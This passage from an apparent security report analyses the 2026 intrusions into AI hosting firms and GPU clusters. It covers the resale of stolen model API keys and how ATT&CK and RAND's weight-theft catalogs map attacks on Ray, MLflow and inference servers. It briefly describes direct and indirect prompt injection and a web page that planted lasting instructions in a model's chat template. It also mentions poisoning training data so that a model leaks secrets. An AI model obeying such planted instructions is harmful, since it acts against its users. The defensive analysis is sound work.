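| Brev, October 4 to 20 | Not given | Possibly SSH keys to customers' machines | The entry point; whether anyone used the keys |

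The entries for Lightning AI and Andromeda give little detail. Read and McCarthy write that all the public reports up to the end of October described intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. They don't break this down by company, and most of the investigations were still under way. Andromeda called its case part of an "industry-wide attack".

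The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign had already hit Lightning AI with a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that other people install. Intruders could have used credentials stolen in that attack to gain access in October, but Read and McCarthy don't make that connection.

The Brev incident could be the most serious for model weights. The Tom's Hardware story that Wiz links to reports 16 days of unauthorised activity and the possible exposure of SSH keys to customers' virtual machines. Anyone with such a key could copy any checkpoint or credential that its account can read. The story reports no evidence of misuse, but that is only modest reassurance so early in an investigation, since Fireworks said much the same about its customers' models a month before it reported otherwise. Customers should replace the keys and check their own machines for unfamiliar logins.

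### The resale of stolen model access

Thieves can sell the use of a stolen model key through brokers, who forward buyers' requests to the model at the key owner's expense. Fireworks linked its October 6 intrusion to a financially motivated group involved in this trade.

Read and McCarthy traced what happened to two companies' keys after one of the autumn's breaches, at a vendor they don't name. Both keys were for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers, and both had previously been used heavily from the vendor's machines.

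Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested keys from several organisations in a one-minute sweep. With each of the two keys, someone using a home internet address made one request for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one for Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. Over the next few days, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day on both keys, about a minute apart. Wiz interprets these calls as checks that the keys still worked.

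Four days after the first test, the intruders began using one of the keys heavily. They sent requests from dozens of addresses, trying one model after another. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and bulk traffic began 22 seconds after that. Over the following thirty hours, the intruders made about 800,000 calls, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. Anthropic's Opus models accounted for three quarters of the successful calls.

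The key allowed requests that Amazon could route to data centres worldwide. This spread the load, so Amazon rejected only about 6% of calls for exceeding its rate limits. The owner could have restricted the key to the vendor's addresses and to the models the vendor needed. Even an alert on the first call from a home connection would have given the owner four days' warning.

The delay fits an account by Google's threat researchers, in which some groups steal access and others resell it. In the cases they investigated, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access (Greig). Renting the largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 would have cost over $3 million a year, or over $8,000 a day. Intruders at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $600,000 worth of AI credits with one stolen key (The Hacker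 News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026)).

Some buyers may want the models' output more than cheap access. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, and CommandCode both blamed their intrusions on attempted distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The OpenCode intruders may have obtained AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). People on social media have reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars.

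Stores of environment variables also hold other valuable data. Someone allegedly used keys that customers kept at Railway, a hosting company, to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Zeabur, another host, is closing because of its breach.

### Credentials, suppliers and software flaws

None of the entry points reported so far was a flaw in machine-learning software:

| Reported way in | Companies |
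|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Fireworks (October 6), Zeabur, Lightning AI |
| A supplier | Fireworks (October 24), Warp; through Fireworks, also Uber, Cursor and Notion |
| The company's own build or legacy systems | Railway, OpenCode |
| A flaw in machine-learning software | None |
| None given by Wiz | Andromeda, Brev, CommandCode, Northflank, Trigger.dev, Chainstack |

The first two rows overlap, because at Uber and Cursor the supplier's breach mattered mainly because it exposed credentials. The last row covers half of Wiz's twelve companies, so machine-learning flaws may still turn up there. Such a flaw could also have started the Fireworks intrusion, since nobody has explained how the intruders got their first credentials there. LiteLLM's malicious release can't explain that theft, because it appeared about two weeks later, but the altered versions from March could have leaked keys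 that still worked in October.

Attackers have used flaws in Ray, LiteLLM and similar tools to get into clusters, but they mostly scanned the internet for exposed systems. The autumn's intruders targeted companies that keep many customers' secrets in one place. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, and Wiz saw agents at work in the intrusion that began with a stolen Kubernetes token. Agents can try stolen credentials at many companies in parallel, which favours that approach over searching for new flaws.

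Weights appear in the reports on only one of the twelve companies, and even in that case the group that Fireworks identified trades in access to models. A stolen key is more convenient for that trade than a copy of the weights, because the victim pays for the computing and the thief can use models such as Claude, whose weights are not publicly available. However, the owner can cancel a key.

These cases probably understate weight theft somewhat. The owner of an abused key eventually gets a bill, but copying a checkpoint generates no bill and may leave no record if download logging is off. The twelve companies are also hosting and tool companies that chose to disclose a breach, so they are poor evidence about the developers of the most valuable models.

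## How ATT&CK's Cloud and Containers matrices describe these intrusions

Stolen credentials were the most commonly reported way into the companies breached in the autumn of 2026, and ATT&CK has covered them for years. The attacks on Ray, MLflow and inference servers are a harder test of ATT&CK, because most company networks don't run such software. A defender who looks up one of these attacks needs a description that fits it, a log to watch and a change to make.

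### The missing columns

MITRE tags each technique with the platforms it applies to, such as Windows, Linux or containers. A platform's matrix shows only the techniques tagged with that platform and leaves out any tactic that has no such techniques.

In August 2026, MITRE's Containers matrix had ten of the 15 tactics (columns) in the full matrix for company systems. Two of the missing tactics cover preparations before an intrusion, so their absence matters little. The other three are collection (gathering the data to steal), command and control (communicating with malware on the victim's machines) and exfiltration (getting the data out).

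MITRE's Cloud matrix has columns for collection and exfiltration, and so does MITRE's narrower matrix for rented infrastructure, such as virtual machines and storage buckets. Number of techniques in each column:

| Tactic | Containers | Cloud | Rented infrastructure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Execution | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Persistence | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Privilege escalation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
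| Defense evasion | 5, now in two columns | 12 | 9 |
| Credential access | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Discovery | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Lateral movement | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Collection | None | 5 | 4 |
| Command and control | None | None | None |
| Exfiltration | None | 3 | 2 |
| Impact | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The cloud figures predate April 2026, when MITRE split defense evasion in two. The broad Cloud matrix is probably older than the narrower one, which would explain why it has fewer discovery techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK® techniques for Containers*, a reference page from the security company Glexia, lists 48 techniques. That is more than the Containers matrix shows, presumably because Glexia counts sub-techniques, the narrower variants of a technique, separately.

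The Containers matrix has nothing about theft, but this is mainly a labelling gap, because other ATT&CK matrices cover it. Copying a checkpoint from inside a pod falls under the Linux matrix, which already includes techniques for copying files off a machine, and downloading one from a bucket falls under the Cloud matrix. Someone who runs Kubernetes and opens only the Containers matrix will miss both, so the operator of a GPU cluster needs all three matrices.

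The Containers matrix has one lateral-movement technique, which covers stolen tokens and similar credentials. It describes the ARTEX attacker, who moved through a Kubernetes cluster using one service-account token after another, but not the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers, who spread from Ray's head node to its workers without any further credentials.

MITRE's summary of version 20, released in October, doesn't mention containers, so the columns have probably stayed the same.

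### Versions 18 to 20

MITRE has changed ATT&CK a good deal since ShadowRay 2.0 became public, though little of the change concerns AI clusters. These are the totals for company systems:

| Version | Released | Tactics | Techniques | Detection strategies | Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 691 | 1,739 |
| 19 | April 28, 2026 | 15 | 222 | 697 | 1,758 |
| 20 | October 13, 2026 | 15 | 227 | 703 | 1,770 |

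In version 18 of ATT&CK, MITRE replaced the detection notes on each technique with detection strategies. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes these as high-level approaches to detecting a technique. Each strategy contains analytics that apply the approach to one platform. An analytic refers to data components, which are kinds of events a defender can collect.

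MITRE's notes for ATT&CK version 18 list all 106 data components for company systems, including pod creation, cloud storage access and network traffic flow. None is specific to GPUs, RDMA or training jobs. Scheduled job creation refers to tasks that a computer runs at set times or on a trigger, rather than to training jobs. Version 19 revised many of the components and version 20 revised more, but neither added one for company systems.

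Version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging the tools that detect intruders. It also added techniques including Query Public AI Services, in which intruders use a chatbot to research their targets, and Generate Content, which covers fake documents and voices whether or not AI made them. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes both techniques as ways of preparing or supporting an attack, and neither targets the victim's AI system.

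Version 20 of ATT&CK comes closer to describing these intrusions. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, counts nine additions, matching the rise of five techniques and four sub-techniques in MITRE's totals. Two of the new techniques are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives a model hostile instructions himself, and indirect prompt injection, in which he hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page. Another is Anti-Automation Evasion, which, judging by its name, covers getting past checks meant to stop automated visitors. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also lists data theft by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which intruders use to get around multi-factor login. These are probably the other two new techniques.

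These techniques cover cases where a model follows bad instructions. They matter to companies that run agents. The NemoClaw demonstration, in which a web page planted lasting instructions in a model's chat template, could reasonably be classed as prompt injection. The techniques don't describe a stranger who submits a job, replaces an adapter or copies a checkpoint. MITRE keeps a separate knowledge base, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has been extending it.

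### The ShadowRay entry

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) is ATT&CK's entry C0045 for the first campaign against Ray clusters. It lists ten techniques, here with the tactic that each one serves:

| Tactic | Technique | What MITRE recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | Obtain Capabilities: Tool | The attackers used the XMRig miner and Interactsh, a callback service |
| Initial access | Exploit Public-Facing Application | They used CVE-2023-48022 on exposed Ray servers to steal computing power and expose data |
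| Execution | Python | They opened reverse shells with a standard Python module |
| Persistence and privilege escalation | Unix Shell Configuration Modification | They ran commands on interactive and reverse shells |
| Privilege escalation | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | They downloaded a program to gain root access |
| Stealth | Encrypted/Encoded File | They disguised Python code with Base64 |
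| Credential access | Password file dumping | They printed the file of password hashes |
| Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery | They made victims send DNS queries, which revealed their IP addresses |
| Command and control | Ingress Tool Transfer | They downloaded XMRig to the victims |
| Impact | Compute Hijacking | They mined cryptocurrency on the victims' GPUs |

Most of these lines would fit an attack on any Linux server. Only about three of the ten techniques (the exploit, the root exploit and the mining) appear in the Containers matrix.

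Some of MITRE's lines are loosely written. The shell-configuration technique covers editing the file that runs when a user opens a shell, but MITRE's text mentions only running commands. MITRE also calls the disguised code "Base64-encrypted", although Base64 is an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A defender with some background knowledge can still use both lines.

The exploit line touches on a dispute between Oligo and Anyscale over whether the missing login is a vulnerability. MITRE calls it one and notes that the vendor, Anyscale, disagrees. The label fits either view, because MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* page in D3FEND, its companion knowledge base, defines the weakness as a software bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration.

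ATT&CK also has a technique called External Remote Services, which includes services that need no login, such as exposed Docker and Kubernetes interfaces. It is arguably the better match for Ray. Listing both techniques would have helped, because someone who believes that nothing in Ray was "exploited" might look under External Remote Services first.

Oligo's account contains several things that the entry omits:

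- The attackers' commands reached the cluster as jobs, and Ray's job history kept them. The entry never mentions a job.
- The machines held passwords, keys and access tokens.
- KubeRay had excessive rights on at least one cluster.
- The attackers used other miners besides XMRig.

MITRE had a reason to omit the secrets. Oligo mostly showed that attackers could reach them, and a knowledge base of what attackers did shouldn't list everything they could have done. The entry does include the password hashes, and the exploit line's reference to exposed sensitive data is a fair summary.

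That reason doesn't apply to the jobs, which the attackers certainly submitted. A defender who reads only the ATT&CK entry learns to look for reverse shells and miners, but doesn't learn that the cluster may already have a record of the attackers' commands.

As of February 2026, MITRE hadn't changed the entry since December 2024, so it still described the flaw as unpatched three months after Ray 2.52.0 added an optional login. The entry covered activity only through March 2024, before the second campaign began.

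### Four conditions and eight behaviours

For ATT&CK to help against a given behaviour, it has to meet four conditions:

1. A technique describes the behaviour.
2. MITRE lists the technique for the platform where it happens.
3. The detection guidance points to a log that machine-learning clusters produce.
4. The recommended mitigation works on such a cluster.

The table applies them to eight behaviours from the attacks and demonstrations on these systems. "Partly" means that the guidance works only on some clusters or only after the operator adapts it.

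| Behaviour | Closest techniques | Right platform | Usable log | Mitigation applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting a job without a login | Exploit Public-Facing Application; External Remote Services | Yes | Partly | Yes: restrict the network |
| Spreading through the scheduler | Software Deployment Tools; in Kubernetes, Deploy Container | Yes | Kubernetes yes, Ray barely | Partly |
| Reading checkpoint locations from a tracker | Data from Information Repositories | Linux yes, Containers no | Partly | Yes, once the tracker has a login |
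| Copying a checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage; Data from Network Shared Drive; Transfer Data to Cloud Account | Cloud and Linux yes, Containers no | Yes, if download logging is on | Yes |
| Replacing weights through a management interface | Data Manipulation | Linux yes, Containers no | Only for changes on disk | Partly |
| Attacking a worker inside a job | Exploitation of Remote Services | Linux yes, Containers no | Partly | Partly |
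| Escaping a GPU container | Escape to Host | Yes | Partly | Yes: update the toolkit |
| Hiding GPU use | Masquerading; Disable or Modify Tools | Yes | No | Partly |

Every behaviour has at least a loosely fitting technique, so the first condition rules out none of them. Detection is the weakest column, because only copying a checkpoint from a cloud bucket matches a log that an operator can simply switch on.

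### How the detection guidance works on a cluster

MITRE chose *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) as the technique for ShadowRay. It covers containers, rented cloud infrastructure, Linux and four other platforms, and lists Weizman, who reported the 2021 Kubeflow campaign, as a contributor. Its detection analytic for containers, reproduced in Glexia's *Analytic 0222*, looks for three events in order: a suspicious request in the application's logs, a container process that starts a shell, and a connection to the internet or the cloud's metadata service.

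A hostile Ray job does all of this, but so do many ordinary jobs. The request looks like any other submission, and Ray accepts it. Y-Security's *DET0080 Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2025), a copy of the parent strategy, lists an error between the request and the new process, but Ray normally returns no error when it accepts a job. Ray exists to start programs, so a shell under a Ray worker is weak evidence of an attack. Outgoing connections are stronger evidence, especially those to a callback service, but researchers' jobs also download datasets and packages.

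The analytic fits MLflow's webhook flaw slightly better, since the attack made the server contact the metadata service. But a tracking server that gets its storage keys from that service contacts it routinely, so an operator would need to know what is normal for that machine. The attack doesn't open a shell either, so a rule that requires all three events would miss it.

For Ray, checking where each job came from is more useful. Jobs should come from a few known addresses, and a request from anywhere else deserves attention even if the job looks harmless. ATT&CK's data component for application logs could cover records of these requests, but operators have to make that link themselves. They also have to send the records off the head node, where an intruder could delete them.

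ATT&CK covers spreading between nodes better for Kubernetes than for Ray. To run code on another Kubernetes node, an intruder normally creates a pod there, and the API server can log the request. ATT&CK version 18 includes a detection strategy for Deploy Container that covers both the control plane and the nodes, and it would apply to the ARTEX attacker's privileged pod. An intruder who spreads through Ray creates no pod, even if the cluster runs on Kubernetes, because the existing workers run the new tasks. The nearest technique is Software Deployment Tools, which fits Ray's scheduler well because it covers intruders who use a company's own central software to run commands on many machines. However, looking for unusual deployments works best where administrators install software on a schedule, and a busy Ray cluster may place thousands of tasks an hour.

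Microsoft's own products have the same difficulty. Microsoft matched its Kubernetes alerts to ATT&CK's container techniques, and those alerts draw on requests to the Kubernetes API and activity on the nodes. Jobs submitted to Ray's own interface would appear only in the node activity, as new processes.

ATT&CK needs the least adaptation for data theft, because intruders copied valuable files long before anyone trained large models. Its techniques apply to a checkpoint bucket just as they do to a bucket of medical records. Cloud storage access is one of the 106 data components, and the remedies (narrow permissions, and rules on who may read the bucket from where) are appropriate. The operator still has to turn on download logging. Theft from a shared folder is harder to detect because the training workers also read from it.

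An intruder who reads checkpoint locations in an experiment tracker such as MLflow leaves at most a line in a web server's log. If the server has no login, that line records an IP address but no user. ATT&CK's technique for information repositories assumes something like a company wiki, where a defender can question why an accountant is reading engineering documents. A defender can't do that on a tracker that doesn't identify its users.

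ATT&CK's closest technique for replaced weights is Data Manipulation, which covers changing data to mislead the people who rely on it. File monitoring would reveal a checkpoint swapped on disk, but not new weights loaded into a running SGLang server. To detect those, an operator would need to keep a log of calls to the management interface, which ATT&CK could again treat as an application log, or regularly compare the weights in memory with the signed originals.

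Attacks on workers inside a job don't fit neatly under either of two ATT&CK techniques. The technique that MITRE used for ShadowRay includes misconfigurations, but only on internet-facing systems. Exploitation of Remote Services covers attacks from inside the network, but MITRE describes it in terms of a programming error. PyTorch's remote-call feature runs on an internal network and behaves as its developers intended, so an analyst could use either label only by reading its definition loosely. Adding misconfiguration to the definition of Exploitation of Remote Services would remove the ambiguity.

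Segmenting the network is the correct mitigation for these workers, but the usual advice to update software helps only if the developers consider the behaviour a flaw, as vLLM's did and PyTorch's didn't.

Escape to Host fits the NVIDIA toolkit flaws best. It is a container technique that covers escapes through software vulnerabilities, and updating the toolkit fixes the flaws. Detection is possible in principle because module loading is one of ATT&CK's data components. An agent could flag a privileged program that loads a library from a container's file system, as the toolkit's hook did in NVIDIAScape, but only if the operator allows agents on GPU nodes.

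Of these behaviors, ATT&CK describes hiding GPU use least well. Masquerading covers the ShadowRay 2.0 miners that posed as kernel threads. Version 19's Disable or Modify Tools covers tampering with the data that security tools collect, and it has a sub-technique for displaying a fake security screen that reports all is well, such as a false Windows Security window. The misleading 0% on Ray's dashboard doesn't fit, because the dashboard is not a security tool and nobody has shown that the attackers altered it. The nearest data component, Host Status, is general. An operator could perhaps file a GPU's power draw and process list under it, but no component directs defenders to them.

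### A new technique or a better analytic

Existing techniques cover the eight behaviours only loosely, so MITRE could reasonably consider adding some for AI clusters, but there are good reasons not to add many. A technique is supposed to apply to any product, and details of a particular attack belong in procedures. If Ray's job interface had its own technique, so could Slurm's, Kubeflow's and Ollama's management functions, and the 227 techniques would soon become a product list. Products also disappear, and a technique named after the abandoned TorchServe would already be mostly of historical interest.

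General techniques also keep in one place knowledge that a specialised list would scatter. After the Ray attackers got in, they installed miners, hid them and left themselves a way back, as they would on any Linux server. A security team with ordinary detection for these steps can notice the attack without knowing what Ray is.

But a technique label can create false confidence. Security teams often colour in an ATT&CK matrix to show which techniques they can detect. A team with rules for web-server errors might colour in Exploit Public-Facing Application and assume that its Ray clusters are covered. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page describes a case study of 144 detection rules that used Windows security logs. The study shows that matching rules to techniques doesn't by itself reveal how deep or good the coverage is. *Containers Matrix*, a third-party guide, warns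 against colouring a box green after finding one way to carry out a technique, because attackers usually have others.

MITRE faced a similar choice over containers and added the Containers matrix in 2021. Before then, analysts could describe an attack through Docker using Linux techniques, but these were a poor fit for actions such as starting a container through an exposed interface. In 2020, Microsoft had published a Kubernetes matrix modelled on ATT&CK. MITRE added techniques for actions rather than products, so Deploy Container covers both Docker and Kubernetes, and Escape to Host covers any container software.

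At the time, MITRE acknowledged that most known attacks on containers ended in cryptocurrency mining, but contributors had told it that data theft through containers was under-reported. GPU clusters are in a similar position now. Mining is common, and Fireworks is the main reported case of intruders reaching model weights. This similarity is a reason to add coverage of GPU clusters to ATT&CK. It also shows the limits of a new matrix, because the Containers matrix still has no column for data theft, even though concern about such theft helped justify creating it.

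By that precedent, the best candidate would be a technique or sub-technique for submitting work to a cluster's scheduler. It would cover a stranger's Ray job, a forged Slurm credential and a notebook that starts containers, all of which lead the cluster to run the intruder's code as if it were a user's. MITRE has already done something similar by creating a sub-technique for the command tools and interfaces of Docker and Kubernetes. However, while attackers have submitted Ray jobs in two well-documented campaigns, no public report describes an attacker forging a Slurm credential, so for now the technique might in effect cover only Ray.

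MITRE could help defenders sooner by improving the analytics, which already name products where that is useful. In Y-Security's copy, the Windows analytic for exploited applications names the logs of IIS, Microsoft's web server. Analytics could also name Ray's job history, an MLflow server's request log or SGLang's management calls, without requiring a new technique. MITRE added 31 analytics for company systems between versions 18 and 20, so adding a handful for AI clusters would be modest work.

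A GPU data component would be harder to define, since power, clock speeds and memory use come from different tools on different cards. It would also be useful outside AI companies, because ATT&CK already has a technique for mining cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs.

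## How weight-theft catalogs describe these intrusions

ATT&CK has a technique that at least loosely matches each of the eight behaviours above. RAND's weight-theft catalog lists more AI software than ATT&CK does, but it omits behaviour that doesn't help an attacker get closer to the weights.

### Five grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each grade has a matching security level, which includes every protection in the levels below it.

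| Grade | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Lone professionals; skilled groups attacking without a chosen target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
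| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Most state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The strongest states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

RAND's researchers considered SL5 unattainable when they wrote.

The ShadowRay and PoeLLM operators scanned the internet for anyone they could infect, so they probably belong in OC2. The intruders at Fireworks look more like OC3. The OC grades are based on human labour, so they are somewhat dated. The ARTEX attacker's AI agents tried stolen keys at many companies in parallel, which would probably have taken a team in 2024.

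For each grade, RAND's experts scored every attack vector from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (over 80%). The score is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protections. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a theft that needs several steps is harder than the score of any one step suggests. Most of the experts considered the scores for AI-specific vectors very uncertain.

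### The vectors that touch cluster software

RAND's closest match to the flaws in Ray, MLflow and the inference servers is "Discovering existing vulnerabilities in the ML stack". It describes attackers who "exploit preexisting vulnerabilities in the ML software and hardware stack" to run code or otherwise weaken security. Its examples include the TorchServe flaws that Oligo called ShellTorch, four critical MLflow flaws from January 2024, and LeftoverLocals. RAND also warns that PyTorch, TensorFlow and NVIDIA's CUDA may have too many dependencies, or be too flexible, to secure reliably.

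RAND suggests that LeftoverLocals might expose model weights, but the attack doesn't reach the part of GPU memory that holds them.

Seven vectors, with RAND's wording and scores, cover most of the reported cases:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | A case it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering existing vulnerabilities in the ML stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | MLflow's webhook flaw |
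| Intentional ML supply chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | The altered LiteLLM releases |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Kubeflow dashboards open to the internet |
| Alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Kubernetes consoles without a password |
| Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Forgotten training checkpoints |
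| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Tokens in scripts on GitHub |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Notion's transcripts at Fireworks |

The low scores for amateurs are consistent with PoeLLM infecting more than 3,400 servers, because each score applies to a single arbitrary company, while a scanner tries every address it can find. At a 1% chance per target, 10,000 targets would yield about 100 victims. The risk is much higher than the score for a company that already has an open management interface.

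RAND wrongly lists ShadowRay as an example of supply chain compromise. The attackers sent jobs to an interface that worked as its developers intended, and nobody had tampered with Ray before its users installed it. The case belongs under incorrect configuration if one accepts Anyscale's view of the missing login, or under RAND's vector for reported but unpatched vulnerabilities if one accepts Oligo's. The choice matters because someone worried about the supply chain vets suppliers and checks packages, neither of which closes an open port.

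RAND also writes that Ray's flaws allowed attackers to "compromise models". Oligo's evidence for the first campaign showed only that they could have.

### The eight behaviours in RAND's list

| Behaviour | Closest RAND vector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a job without a login | Incorrect configuration | ShadowRay is an example, under the wrong vector |
| Spreading through the scheduler | Expanding illegitimate access | Broad heading |
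| Reading checkpoint locations from a tracker | Vulnerabilities in the ML stack | MLflow is an example, but for other flaws |
| Copying a checkpoint | Additional copies of sensitive data | Named |
| Replacing weights through a management interface | None | Missing |
| Attacking a worker inside a job | Vulnerabilities in the ML stack | Broad heading |
| Escaping a GPU container | Vulnerabilities in the ML stack | Broad heading |
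| Hiding GPU use | None | Missing |

Some headings are broad enough to group intrusions that need unrelated remedies. A vector for "the ML stack" covers both a PyTorch worker that unpickles a message from an untrusted sender and an NVIDIA hook that loads a library from a malicious container image. The heading for spreading also fits loosely, because RAND mostly has in mind an intruder who uses one foothold to get more credentials, while Ray's scheduler runs code on every node without requiring any.

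The catalog omits the replacement of weights because RAND limited its work to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and excluded attacks on a model's integrity or availability. RAND discusses attackers who manipulate a model's behaviour only as a step towards theft, for instance when the model detects malicious network traffic.

Compute hijacking is also out of scope, although RAND doesn't list it among the exclusions. RAND mentions it in the ShadowRay example as something else the attackers did. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of theft, but an operator who plans only from this list could dismiss a cryptocurrency miner as a nuisance, when a miner on a training node means that a stranger can run code within reach of the checkpoint keys.

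RAND's catalog leaves out hiding because it lists only the steps that bring an attacker closer to the weights, even though a thief has as much reason to hide as a cryptominer does. RAND covers detection in its security levels. From SL3 up, it recommends that companies look for anomalies such as jumps in network throughput or unusually long connections, but none of its examples is a GPU reading.

MITRE's ATLAS covers more than theft. RAND took several examples from it, including the malicious package that reached users of PyTorch's test releases in December 2022. ATLAS has its own ShadowRay case study, which covers the jobs that attackers submitted and the credentials and AI files on the clusters, both of which the ATT&CK entry leaves out. Much of the case study concerns what attackers could have collected, so it is more useful for judging what an operator could lose than for establishing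 what was taken. MITRE's recent additions to ATLAS have mostly concerned AI agents, as did those in version 20 of ATT&CK, and they do little to describe attacks on schedulers or checkpoint stores.

### Which security level would have helped

Operators have to work out how RAND's security levels apply to cluster software, because RAND didn't write them specifically for it. The table assumes the victims had extended RAND's weight protections to their other valuable data and services.

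| Intrusion | Protection likely to have stopped or limited it | First appears at |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay; the open notebooks | A firewall between the cluster and the internet | SL1 |
| The Kubernetes takeover with ARTEX | Regular removal of rights that a service doesn't need | SL2 |
| PoeLLM's infections through LiteLLM | Updates to production systems within 21 days | SL2 |
| Theft from Cursor's storage bucket | Access only from the company's network or VPN | SL2 |
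| The supercomputer intrusions of 2020 | A hardware security key for sensitive actions | SL2 |
| Access to unfinished weights at Fireworks | A few central copies, on machines that do nothing less secure | SL3 |
| The altered LiteLLM releases | A security review before any application may run | SL4 |

Fairly ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the reported intrusions, but patching alone isn't enough. The first attack on Marimo came less than ten hours after the flaw was announced, and even SL3 allows seven days to install a critical update on production systems. Only a closed network would have protected a Marimo server from that first attack.

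Some of the lower levels are also harder to meet than they seem. RAND requires a log of access to the weights at SL1, the lowest level, but the large cloud providers leave download logging off by default, so a company that stores checkpoints in a bucket with default settings may not meet SL1.

At SL2, RAND forbids sending unencrypted weights over "public or unencrypted channels". Read literally, this rule excludes most training clusters, because PyTorch's data-parallel mode normally begins by copying the weights between workers without encryption. RAND may not have had those links in mind, since it waits until SL4 to introduce confidential computing, which protects weights while a GPU is using them.

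The requirements for central storage become strict at SL3. The weights must stay in a few managed locations, and researchers can't freely copy them. The machines that hold the weights can't run other organisations' work, which would protect against another tenant who escapes through the NVIDIA toolkit or flips bits in a shared GPU. Outside services can't have access to the weights, so a company that fine-tunes its private model at a provider such as Fireworks can't meet SL3.

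Hardened interfaces also begin at SL3, where even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests several other ways for them to work with the model. An inference server can accept text and return only tokens or their probabilities. For fine-tuning, a researcher can send inputs to the model, receive the final layer's outputs, and send back gradients. Researchers who need to run their own code can do so in an isolated room, or on a server that limits how much data can leave.

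RAND warns that a function that returns any single chosen weight is unsafe, because an attacker can call it repeatedly until they have all the weights. SGLang's function for checking weight updates works much like this. Ollama can upload a whole model to any registry, which is a far larger exposure of the same kind.

One of RAND's example output caps limits the total to 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Another gives each researcher 1 GB a month and limits the number of accounts to 50. Together those accounts could send out 600 GB a year, sixty times the 10 GB limit.

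The monthly quota works well against a lone insider. If the 1 TB model stores its weights at 16 bits, rounding them to 4 bits shrinks it to 250 GB, which would take almost 21 years to copy out through one account. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months, and could take a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 35 GB at 4 bits, within one month. RAND advises companies to assume that thieves will copy weights at 4 bits and to leave a wide margin when setting caps. It also acknowledges that caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

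At SL4, hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth enforces the cap, which covers every connection out of the place where the weights are. RAND's example is a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model. An inference server that sends customers 1.7 GB of text a day, the volume estimated earlier for 5,000 tokens a second, would reach that limit in 29 days.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the sceptics' view for busy inference servers, but the supporters' view for training clusters, which have little reason to send anything out except checkpoints to one approved store. RAND says that setting the threshold needs more research.

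SL4 also allows only applications that pass a thorough review to run on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail this review "because of their many dependencies", so a company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. SL4 also requires hardware that prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, which would stop an intruder from erasing evidence there. Ray's job history has no such protection, and anyone who can submit jobs can erase it.

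An operator looking for rules that deal with schedulers and compute nodes directly will probably get more from NIST's security overlay for supercomputers.

### The 2026 catalog and the researchers' tools

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, covers the know-how that makes models better or cheaper, such as a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. A thief can steal much of this know-how by memorizing it. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in May 2025, and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) that build on the security levels for weights.

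The 44 attack vectors fall into the same nine categories as those in the earlier list. RAND counts 38 as inherited from that list and six as new, none of which concerns cluster software. Five of the six involve people or surveillance, such as former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

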